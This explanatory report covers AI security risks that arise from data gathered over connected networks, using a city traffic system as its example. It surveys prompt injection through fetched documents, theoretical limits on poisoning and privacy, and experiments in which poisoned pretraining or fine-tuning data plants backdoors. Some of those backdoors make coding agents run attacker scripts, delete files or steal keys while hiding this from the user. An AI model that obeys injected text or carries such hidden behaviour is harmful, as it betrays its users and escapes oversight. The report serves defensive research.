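# How dependence on data from connected networks changes the security of AI systems

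## What AI systems take from connected networks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system of the kind now in general use gets its behaviour mostly from data. Its core is a model, a large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model does well on examples, such as predicting the next word of a text or finding the cars in a photograph. Nobody writes the rules out by hand, so whoever supplies the examples has a say in what the model does. It follows, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns, that an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic too. (The NSA is the US National Security Agency, which wrote the guide with five partner agencies.)

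Much of this data arrives over a hyperconnected network, where very many devices, services and people continuously exchange data across the boundaries between organisations. A connected device, or Internet of Things (IoT) device, is a sensor, appliance, vehicle or machine that sends or receives data over a network. The boundaries between organisations make security hard because a company can secure its own database but not a web page that somebody else runs or a stranger's phone.

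### Four routes into one system

Suppose a city installs an AI system that times its traffic lights and answers questions from staff and drivers about delays. The city's connected vehicles, street cameras and road traffic monitoring are ordinary equipment, and all appear among the device groups that the market research firm Transforma Insights tracks. Data enter the system by four routes, and different people control the data on each.

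Before the system runs, its builders collect training data. They might buy a year of phone location records from a mobile operator and trip logs from a carmaker, and have a contractor label every car, bus and bicycle in street footage. For the part that answers questions, they would probably license a language model that another company had trained on text from the public web. The city controls only the footage from its own cameras, and the contractor controls the labels on that footage. The NSA notes that third-party data may be wrong by accident or by malice, and the damage carries over to any model built on an affected one.

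Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or crafted records in the data that a model learns from or looks up. The attacker may want worse results everywhere, or may want to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the city, the trigger could be a particular sticker on the roof of a van. The camera model would report an empty road whenever the sticker is in view, but would otherwise count vehicles correctly and so pass any test that does not include the sticker.

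When a new bridge opens, many people drive differently, and the data the system receives may no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Engineers call this change over time data drift. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent records, which here means the phones' latest traces, the jams and accidents that drivers report through an app, and the corrections that staff make to the forecasts. Anyone with the app can file a report, so the public now partly controls the training data. From the numbers alone, a campaign of false reports can look much like a real change in traffic. NSA wants operators to guard such feedback as strictly as the original training data.

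If the city would rather not hold records of people's trips, it could use federated learning, in which devices keep their raw data and send only model updates to a server that combines them. Each car would train a copy of the model on its own trips and send back the changes to the model's numbers. But the city could then no longer inspect the records behind an update that looks odd.

Retraining is too slow to keep up with events such as a burst water main, so the system also uses retrieval, which means looking up documents at the moment of use and giving them to a model along with the question. When a driver asks whether the ring road is open, software fetches the roadworks notices, the stadium's calendar and the water company's web page, and the model composes an answer from them. Retrieval does not change the model's own numbers. Slides by Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, show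 the same arrangement for a business, where documents, databases and the web feed a language model that can also trigger calls to outside applications or generate email. In the city, the outside applications might include the message signs above the motorway.

On this route, control lies with whoever writes the documents that the software might fetch. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the fetched documents as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words the model should obey. A contractor's notice could therefore include an instruction to report the ring road as closed. Placing text in material that a model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction is called prompt injection. The taxonomy of attacks in NIST (2025), as the OECD summarises it, separates direct injection, where the user types the text, from indirect injection, where the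 text arrives in fetched material. Connection to a network makes indirect injection possible, since the attacker doesn't need an account on the city's system.

The remaining data are the live readings that the system uses to change the lights. Cameras, sensors in the road surface and passing vehicles send them every few seconds. The system acts on them without anyone reviewing them first, because the traffic would have changed by the time a review was finished. The city owns the cameras and road sensors, though the manufacturer may well control the software inside them. The vehicles belong to their drivers and report through the carmaker, over a mobile operator's network. General Motors passed 16 million connected vehicles in 2021 and Toyota passed 10 million, according to IoT Analytics (2026), another market research firm. A city is only one customer of companies this large, so it can ask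 for better security in a carmaker's feed but has little power to require it.

Most readings also have to leave the device before a model can use them. IoT Analytics estimates that under 1% of connected devices had a dedicated AI chip at the end of 2025. The rest can run little more than very small models. Each organisation that relays their readings to a larger model has a chance to alter or copy them.

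Because so many parties handle the data, the city needs a way to keep track of it. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. For a piece of footage, this includes which camera took it, who labelled it and who edited it. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a dataset or model. Others can check it, so the city can hold the contractor to it later. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, add, change or delete data. It needs to cover models as well as people, because the question-answering model has its own account and may be able to read far more than the driver who is questioning it. Data governance is the assignment of responsibility for data: who decides how it is collected, used, protected and deleted, and how these decisions are checked. For example, it establishes who should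 switch off the carmaker's feed if it starts producing nonsense.

### Integrity, accuracy and confidentiality

Data integrity is the degree to which one can trust data to be what their source recorded, without unauthorised change. The *data integrity* entry in NIST's security glossary applies the idea to data in storage, during processing and in transit. Data can keep their integrity and still be wrong, as when a faulty road sensor registers 30 km/h for cars passing at 50 and the reading travels across the network to the traffic system unchanged.

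Under a standard for industrial control systems quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, data integrity concerns the constancy of data values, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. NSA uses a broader definition from the US intelligence community, under which trust in data also depends on their provenance and lineage. By that definition, a record from a dubious source could have poor integrity even if it was delivered unaltered.

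The narrow meaning is more useful because it separates two failures that need different remedies. A checksum or digital signature is a code computed from the data that stops matching if the data change. It can expose tampering that happens after recording, but it can't detect a record that was false to begin with. If someone walks down an empty street with a hundred phones in a handcart, the traffic system registers a jam even though every phone reports its position correctly and every message arrives intact.

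Confidentiality means protecting data from people who have no right to read it, and it can fail while every other security property holds. A thief who copies a city's phone records learns where the residents sleep without altering the records.

### How many devices there are

IoT Analytics estimates that there were 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier, with 45% of them in enterprise use. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which carried the firm's October release, describes the 21.1 billion as a projection from data for the first half of the year.

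Other analysts' totals range from nearly the same as the firm's to less than a quarter of it. The table compares the firm's total, and the mobile-network figure from IoT Analytics' *Cellular IoT market update 2026* (2026), with figures from Transforma Insights, the equipment maker Ericsson (*IoT connections outlook*), and the consultancy Analysys Mason (Saunders, 2026, *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*).

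| Source | Total, 2025 | On mobile networks | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | 4.7 billion | Internet-enabled objects, without computers, tablets and smartphones |
| Transforma Insights | 21.3 billion | 2.4 billion | Remote sensing and actuating devices, with the hubs that gather their data |
| Ericsson | 22.3 billion | 4.5 billion | Short-range and wide-area connections |
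| Saunders | More than 4 billion | No separate figure | Mainly mobile and low-power wide-area connections |

Analysys Mason's total is low because it leaves out Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which most of the world's connected devices use. The firm's written definition (Mackenzie, 2020, *IoT forecast*) covers mobile connections and low-power wide-area ones, which are long-range radio links for devices that send very little data. Its latest forecast (Saunders and Kasujee, 2026, *IoT forecast*) covers the same two kinds. Subtracting the 17.5 billion short-range connections from Ericsson's total leaves 4.9 billion, which is roughly Analysys Mason's figure, so the gap between the two totals comes almost entirely from which connections each firm counts.

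The agreement among the three high totals, all near 21 or 22 billion, is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the totals are made up of different mixes of devices. IoT Analytics counts nearly twice as many devices on mobile networks as Transforma Insights, so Transforma's total must include about 2.5 billion more devices of other kinds. China probably accounts for part of the difference in mobile counts. *Does China Really Dominate the World in Cellular IoT?*, published by IoT For All, gives Transforma's reasoning: the three big Chinese operators claimed almost 2.5 billion connections at the end of 2022, but the firm thought 1.5 billion was more accurate, partly because the operators define a connection differently. *Cellular connected IoT devices to hit 6.5bn by 2030* (Rogerson, 2026) reports another mobile figure for 2025, 4.2 billion, from the research firm Berg Insight.

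All of them also depend on what counts as a device. IoT Analytics' *Our areas of coverage* leaves out smartphones, tablets and computers, while the mobile operators' association GSMA (2019) includes smartphones and tablets in its definition. This matters for AI because phones may well be the traffic system's richest source of data. IoT Analytics also leaves out the simple radio tags that shops and warehouses attach to goods. According to the RAIN Alliance, four manufacturers shipped 42.7 billion chips for such tags in 2025 alone, about twice IoT Analytics' total for connected devices.

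The number of devices is a poor guide to the volume of data. A utility meter sends a small packet now and then, while Saunders reports that an electric car typically generates several gigabytes a month, compared with 50 megabytes to 1 gigabyte for a car with a combustion engine. Total mobile network traffic grew 22% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Ericsson. For most operators, the traffic that users send is growing faster than the traffic they receive. Ericsson (2026) attributes this mainly to communication apps, shared photos and videos, and cloud storage, so people account for more of that growth than sensors do. None of these firms estimates how much of this data ends up in AI systems.

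### The claim in four parts

Writers on networks often move from this growth to a warning. Mobile operators hold their subscribers' locations, habits and usage history, and Hossain and Vera-Rivera (2025), in *6G Cellular Networks*, argue that training AI on such data exposes them to attack and to accidental breach. The UK government's *Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (2025) concludes that combining AI with connected devices amplifies both attacks on models and worries about privacy. From there it is a short step to the claim that the volume and sensitivity of networked data make data integrity and data governance central to AI security. In that form the claim is too loose to test. It contains four narrower ones:

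1. AI systems depend on sources that their operators do not control.
2. A few bad records can do serious harm.
3. The data that these systems collect are sensitive, and they leak.
4. Provenance and access control reduce these risks.

Any of the four could be false while the others are true. A city might depend heavily on outsiders' data and still be safe from poisoning if an attacker had to fake half the phones in town. Vassilev's slides, however, give the necessary share of training data as about 0.001%, and an attack on that scale would take few resources. Sensitive records might go into a model and never appear in its output. And a poisoned dataset can have a flawless provenance record that lists the web page the poisoned data came from.

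Testing claims about how connected data affects AI security takes several kinds of evidence, because each has limits. A mathematical proof can establish what no defence could achieve, but only under assumptions that real systems may not meet. In laboratory experiments, the experimenters plant the bad records themselves, so a successful attack doesn't show that an outsider could have inserted them. Measurements of live systems can show whether an outsider could do so, but not whether anyone has. Incident reports record actual attacks, except those that nobody noticed or that the victims kept quiet, and surveys add what organisations know and are willing to admit. Tests of defences cover only the attacks the testers thought to try. Laws and official guidance establish what organisations must or should do, which may differ from what they do. Literature reviews are weaker than any of these for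 testing such claims. The UK government study chose which pairs of technologies to examine partly by the number of Google Scholar results for each, and its researchers had to infer the risks where the papers contained little about security. That method can identify what researchers are worried about, but not how often their worries are justified.

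## Mathematical limits on learning from unverified and sensitive data

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that when a developer can't vouch for the people behind its data, no training method can make up for that without a large loss of accuracy.

Their argument starts with the training data, most of which users write. Half the training text for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media conversations and 27% from web pages, compared with 4% from Wikipedia. Users differ so much that writing style alone often identifies the author. Some of what they write is private, and some accounts are fake. Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019. Using only vetted text would avoid many of these problems, but there is too little of it. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people each writing a page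 a day would produce roughly a quadrillion words in a decade. Large models also seem to reach their best accuracy by memorising their training data, including the private and fake parts.

For each user's data, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would affect the model's errors. The program averages the users' gradients, adjusts the model accordingly, and repeats this many times. Averaging is itself a simple learning problem, so a method that secured all learning would have to secure averaging. Limits on secure averaging therefore also apply to secure training.

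This step has two weaknesses. It rules out a method that secures every learning problem, but a particular problem, such as predicting text, might still be easier to secure than the worst one. Also, a malicious user in ordinary training supplies text rather than a gradient, and may be unable to write text that produces the gradient they want. El-Mhamdi and colleagues respond to the second weakness by citing an earlier proof that malicious data can do as much harm as malicious gradients, but that proof covers linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than language models.

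### What ten fake users can do

Suppose N users each contribute a list of numbers, f of the users are malicious, and every list lies within a distance R of zero. The goal is to find the average of the honest users' lists. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error of at most

$$\frac{f^2R^2}{2(N-f)^2}.$$

The proof needs only two scenarios. Suppose a city opens a bridge and asks 1,000 drivers how it changed their journey times, accepting answers from ten minutes saved to ten minutes lost. Of these drivers, 990 report saving ten minutes and ten report losing ten minutes. The city knows that ten of the 1,000 are fake, but not which ten.

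If the ten who report a loss are the fakes, the honest drivers saved ten minutes on average. But those ten may be real people whose street the bridge has jammed, with the fakes among the other 990. In that case, 980 honest drivers saved ten minutes and ten lost ten minutes, so the average saving was 9.8 minutes. The city sees the same reports in both cases, so any method must treat them the same way. Since the true averages are about 0.2 minutes apart, any answer is wrong by at least about 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, in one of the cases. In general, the gap between the averages is 2fR/(N−f), so the error in one case is at least half of that. Here the square of that minimum error is about 0.0102, twice the 0.0051 that the theorem rules out.

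More computing power wouldn't help, because the reports don't contain the missing information. A city that discards unusual reports removes the fakes in the first case but loses real reports from people on the jammed street in the second. Knowledge from outside the reports would help, such as which accounts belong to real people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore call for better ways to certify data providers, which would help establish the data's provenance.

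Still, six seconds is not much. Even a plain average that rejects out-of-range answers is off by at most 2fR/N, or twelve seconds here, which is within about a factor of two of the best possible guarantee.

The same is true of the paper's own, more alarming example. With one malicious user in a thousand and a model of 10¹² parameters, the squared error is at least about 10⁶. But this is a total over all the parameters, and it assumes that R grows with the square root of their number, so that a typical contribution has a size of about 1 in each. The error per parameter is then about 0.001. Relative to R, the minimum error is f/(N−f), regardless of the number of parameters, so this bound is weak evidence that larger models are easier to poison.

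However, R may be the wrong standard of comparison. When users disagree, their gradients mostly cancel out, so the true average can be much shorter than a typical user's gradient. If it is a thousandth as long, one malicious user in a thousand could cancel it. Small errors can also add up over many rounds of training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe earlier attacks that add a slight but consistent bias at every step, which is hard to detect in any single round and eventually derails training.

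### The price of privacy

The second limit concerns sensitive data, and it depends on a precise definition of privacy. Differential privacy requires that the result of a computation be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Let x be everyone's data, x₋ₙ the same data without user n, and M a method that includes some randomness. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every user n and every set S of possible results,

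$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x_{-n})\in S]+\delta.$$

The number ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, including someone's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1. At ε = 14, a value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite from Apple's iOS 10, it can make a result up to about 1.2 million times more likely, so the guarantee is extremely weak.

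The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. Some developers protect each record separately. If a user repeats a secret in five emails, each protected at ε = 3, the simplest accounting gives a combined factor of e¹⁵, or more than 3 million. Finer accounting gives a lower factor, but it still grows quickly with repetition.

To hide one user's contribution, a method has to add noise about as large as that user's effect on the average. It has to do so for every parameter, since it can't know in advance where the user will stand out. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, turned this intuition into a lower bound. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt it, for any private method of averaging lists of d numbers there are some data on which the expected squared error is at least of the order of

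$$\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)\,d\,R^2}{N^2(\log 2d)^4},$$

where σ is larger for stricter privacy. The bound is close to the best possible: Kattis and Nikolov show that simply adding bell-curve noise to the average comes within a constant factor of the optimum when contributions can point in any direction.

Again taking R to be about √d, El-Mhamdi and colleagues get an error of roughly d²/N² and conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. By that standard, a model with trillions of parameters would need more users than there are people in the world. But this error is again summed over all parameters, and the squared length of a single contribution is about d. Relative to that, the error is d/N², so the number of users only needs to exceed √d, which is a million for a trillion-parameter model. With a billion users, the noise for such a model would be about a thousandth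 as long as a typical contribution, before adjusting for logarithmic factors and the strictness of the privacy setting.

The adapted theorem also omits the condition that restricts Kattis and Nikolov's result to smaller errors. They need it because a method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private and never off by more than R, so no valid lower bound can exceed R². But training computes many averages, and each one uses up some of the privacy allowance. The loss of accuracy is therefore greater than for a single average, and only measurement can show how much greater.

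All this assumes that users trust the server that collects their data. If they don't, each user has to add noise before sending anything. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, found the lowest possible error for this case, up to logarithmic factors. For N users with m records each, it is of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2Nm^2}+\frac{f}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{f}{N}\,G^2,$$

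where G measures how much the honest users' gradients differ. Privacy accounts for the first term and malicious users for the last. The middle term is the extra cost of defending against both at once, and it is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters than there are malicious users, as any large model probably does.

Privacy and robustness conflict here because the server can't distinguish the noise an honest user adds from the false data a malicious user sends. Allouah and colleagues note that the two reinforce each other when the server is trusted. This makes sense, since a method that barely responds to any one user can't respond much to a fake one.

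### Variation among users

In both bridge scenarios, the difficulty was that real people might have had unusual journeys. If all honest drivers had to report the same number, the city could take the majority's answer. Karimireddy and colleagues make this precise. Their aggregation methods recover the true average when honest contributions are identical. Otherwise, the error grows with the variation among users and the share of users who are malicious.

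El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can withstand poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. They also treat data from sensors that the operator owns and audits as a separate case, though this data can still leak private information. So their argument applies much more strongly to the drivers' app than to the city's own road sensors. False data is easier to spot when it comes from the sensors, because two sensors on the same stretch of road should nearly agree, while two drivers can honestly disagree about the best route.

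Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call earlier lower bounds for varied data "essentially vacuous" because those bounds rely on a fixed limit on how far users' gradients differ. No such limit holds even for fitting a straight line. The paper instead lets the differences grow with the average gradient. Users' mean squared distance from that average is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of the average gradient, for constants G and B.

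Under this assumption, no method can guarantee anything once the malicious share reaches 1/(2+B²). Below that point, the error is at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{N-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

and a robust version of the usual training procedure achieves the same rate. With ten fakes among 1,000 users, the guarantee disappears when B² reaches 98, which allows honest gradients to differ from the average by about ten times its length. That is much worse than six seconds. It is also still a worst case: it shows that some set of users would defeat every method, not that real users would.

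If a single model can fit every honest user's data perfectly, then every honest gradient is zero at that model, and G can be zero. The lower bound then falls to zero, as long as the malicious share is small enough. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise prove that training can reach the exact optimum when the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit all the data.

This is a problem for El-Mhamdi and colleagues, because one of their premises is that large models do memorise their data. Their best answer is probably that different users complete the same sentence differently. Some would complete "The greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams, and one model can't fully fit both unless it knows who is writing. If this answer is right, the limit should matter most for questions on which people disagree.

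### How few poisoned records suffice

A model that fits the honest data perfectly can still be unsafe, because those data do not determine how it should respond to an attacker's trigger. Bounds on averages do not address this problem, because they measure how far a model's parameters might move, whereas a backdoor can leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines how poisoned training data can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 features but real emails never use some of them. An attacker can put a mark in an unused feature, add marked spam labelled as legitimate to the training set, and later get marked spam through the filter. Manoj and Blum prove that a fixed number of such examples is enough, however much clean data the developer adds, because clean emails never contain the mark and so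 can't correct what the filter learned about it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports similar results from experiments on language models, where the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

The fixed number of examples in this theorem grows with the flexibility of the model, so it can be large. For the spam filter, something like 200,000 examples would be enough for an attack meant to work 95% of the time, though fewer might do. The attack is impossible if the learner lacks what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity, which is roughly the room to memorize arbitrary answers about irrelevant inputs without changing its answers on real ones.

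Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, reduce the number of poisoned records needed for a backdoor to one. Earlier proofs for a single record assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. This attack requires only general facts, such as the size of the training set, the largest permitted record and the training settings, plus a bound on the model's sensitivity for neural networks. The attacker places one very large record in a random direction, which is nearly at right angles to all the real data when the data has many features.

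Peinemann and colleagues proved that one malicious record can be enough for an attack to succeed if the developer doesn't check the training data. Their study explicitly leaves out detection. For a linear filter with 10,000 features and 1,000 training emails, the proof's formula requires a record at least 44 times as long as the longest legitimate one if the attacker wants 99% confidence, and a basic range check would reject it. Range checks aren't a complete defense, however, because on real datasets the attack worked with records far smaller than the proof requires.

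Changing a model's answer to an ordinary question is a different task, because clean data on that question counteracts the poisoned data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then a training set of N records can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. They prove this for several simple problems. In one, the learner can only memorise separate facts, and the tolerable number of poisoned records is roughly the number of times the fact appears in the data. A fact found in ten thousand documents is therefore much better protected than one found in three. The theory assumes that the attacker can delete records as well as add them, which someone who only posts on the web can't do.

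One existing defence trains many models on different parts of the data and takes a vote among their predictions, so that each poisoned record can sway only a few votes. If the conjecture is right, no defence can outperform this one by more than a constant factor, provided the models learn efficiently enough. Wang and colleagues made the models more efficient and tripled the number of poisoned records that the defence could provably withstand on a set of traffic-sign images, with no loss of accuracy.

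An attacker might instead want to make the model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if a language model's errors respond smoothly to poisoned training data, the damage to its quality grows with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting that share a hundredfold reduces the damage ten-thousandfold. In their training runs, however, damage grew as a fractional power of the share, and the power changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

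Their explanation is that a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. In one typical setting of a simplified model that they can solve exactly, cutting the poisoned data a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold if every feature has plenty of clean examples. If each feature has only a handful, the same cut reduces the damage only tenfold, because a single poisoned record can outweigh the clean ones. This supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues' suggestion that data full of rare cases are easier to poison. However, extending the result to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not yet established.

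## Laboratory experiments with poisoned text

The theorems about backdoors cover models far simpler than a language model, so researchers have also poisoned real language models and counted how many bad records it took. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which appeared in October 2025, was at the time the largest such experiment on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch for the experiment.

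### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount of text.

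The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

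In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls some share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here, and a dataset ten times as large would require ten times as many. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as datasets grow, while the developer has more text to check and the attacker has more places to leave the documents.

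The likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, which also explains Manoj and Blum's result on spam filters. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

Souly and colleagues then took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, which is the group of examples that a training program processes before each adjustment of the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires poisoned examples to be present in a certain number of separate adjustments.

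The pattern also held in fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the experimenters poisoned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

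These results don't establish 250 as a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 in these runs, and gibberish is easy for a model to learn. Their largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was also small compared with the largest commercial models. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Most importantly, they didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, which could remove a backdoor before the model reaches users.

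### Survival through later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents, which are language models that act through software tools, to issue commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the attack can keep changing even if the model has memorised only one command.

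The models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data. The first trained it to imitate good examples, the second trained it to prefer safe answers, and the third used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing tasks.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on Anthropic's own computers without the attacker doing anything. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

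| Parameters | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's headline figure of roughly 92% is the chance of at least one success in 32 tries. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one to work, but it overstates the danger of any single request. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on a single request about 51% of the time with the file path and under 2% with the rare string.

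Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining and the clean model 58.3%, so a customer who checked only ordinary performance would not notice the poisoning. Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file path, success over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

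The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to that 92.7%, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger led to 3.2%. The more effective form is also harder for defenders to filter out, because prose lacks the recognizable format of a transcript.

Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from how they were tested. The file paths appeared in requests to set up machines, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, where the same command would be out of place. Results also varied a lot between training runs. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, success over 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

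A share of 0.1% meant about half a million poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, in five runs across the three model sizes, and none of the finished agents ever issued the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued it at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, or in roughly 22 of 32,000 responses. The behaviour may be harder to learn than gibberish, or post-training may erase weak backdoors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

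The smaller runs are too erratic to give a threshold. With 50,000 poisoned documents, a model with 1.7 billion parameters responded to the rare string on 20.8% of prompts, about five times the average for models of that size trained with ten times as much poison. The 4-billion-parameter model responded on 0.8% of prompts with the same number of poisoned documents, though in a larger body of text. Both rates come from single runs, but they still give reason to doubt the main results' suggestion that a larger model is always easier to poison.

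### Poisoned examples for coding agents

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, or fine-tune on examples that someone else collected. In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers warned that attackers can exploit this to target coding agents, which write and run software. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can cause a user's machine to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on the experiments in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which were carried out at Northeastern University and Microsoft.

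Those experiments used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and a base of about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. The backdoors' three aims were to delete the user's files, leak the commands the user types, and give the attacker remote access. Syros and colleagues hid the trigger in material the agent would read while doing a harmless task. When they added half as many poisoned examples as clean tasks, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of tests on software projects that the models had not seen in training. With a quarter as many, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. In the test that used a tenth as many or fewer, the attack never worked on unfamiliar projects, but it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training.

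These are very large doses. Since each poisoned example came with a matching clean one, a quarter of the training mix was poisoned at the strongest setting. The backdoor worked on unfamiliar projects only if the poisoned examples taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning. Without those acknowledgements, success on such projects fell to 1% or less. Someone who reads the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the backdoor, at least with models of this size.

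The first stage of poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then recovered most or all of the loss but left the backdoor in place. Against the smaller model, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time before this round and 96.2% after it. The attack also worked with other agent software, the programs that pass a model its instructions and execute its commands. The models had learned from examples made with Anthropic's Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% and 91% of the time for the two models. Under OpenAI's Codex, it succeeded 37% and 63% of the time.

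In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. Their backdoor stole the user's passwords and keys once the computer's date reached 2026, while the agent's reply mentioned only the legitimate work. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, which they defined as one that fires on at least 90% of triggered requests. Reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the outcome was mostly due to chance. Four runs with the same data and nearly the same training error ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

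Pallakonda and colleagues conclude, as Souly and colleagues did, that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Their evidence is weaker, though. They never used more than 3,181 clean examples, so poison made up at least 19% of the data in every run that produced a reliable backdoor. It is unknown whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among a million clean ones. An attacker can also use too much poison. In runs where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also fired without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch.

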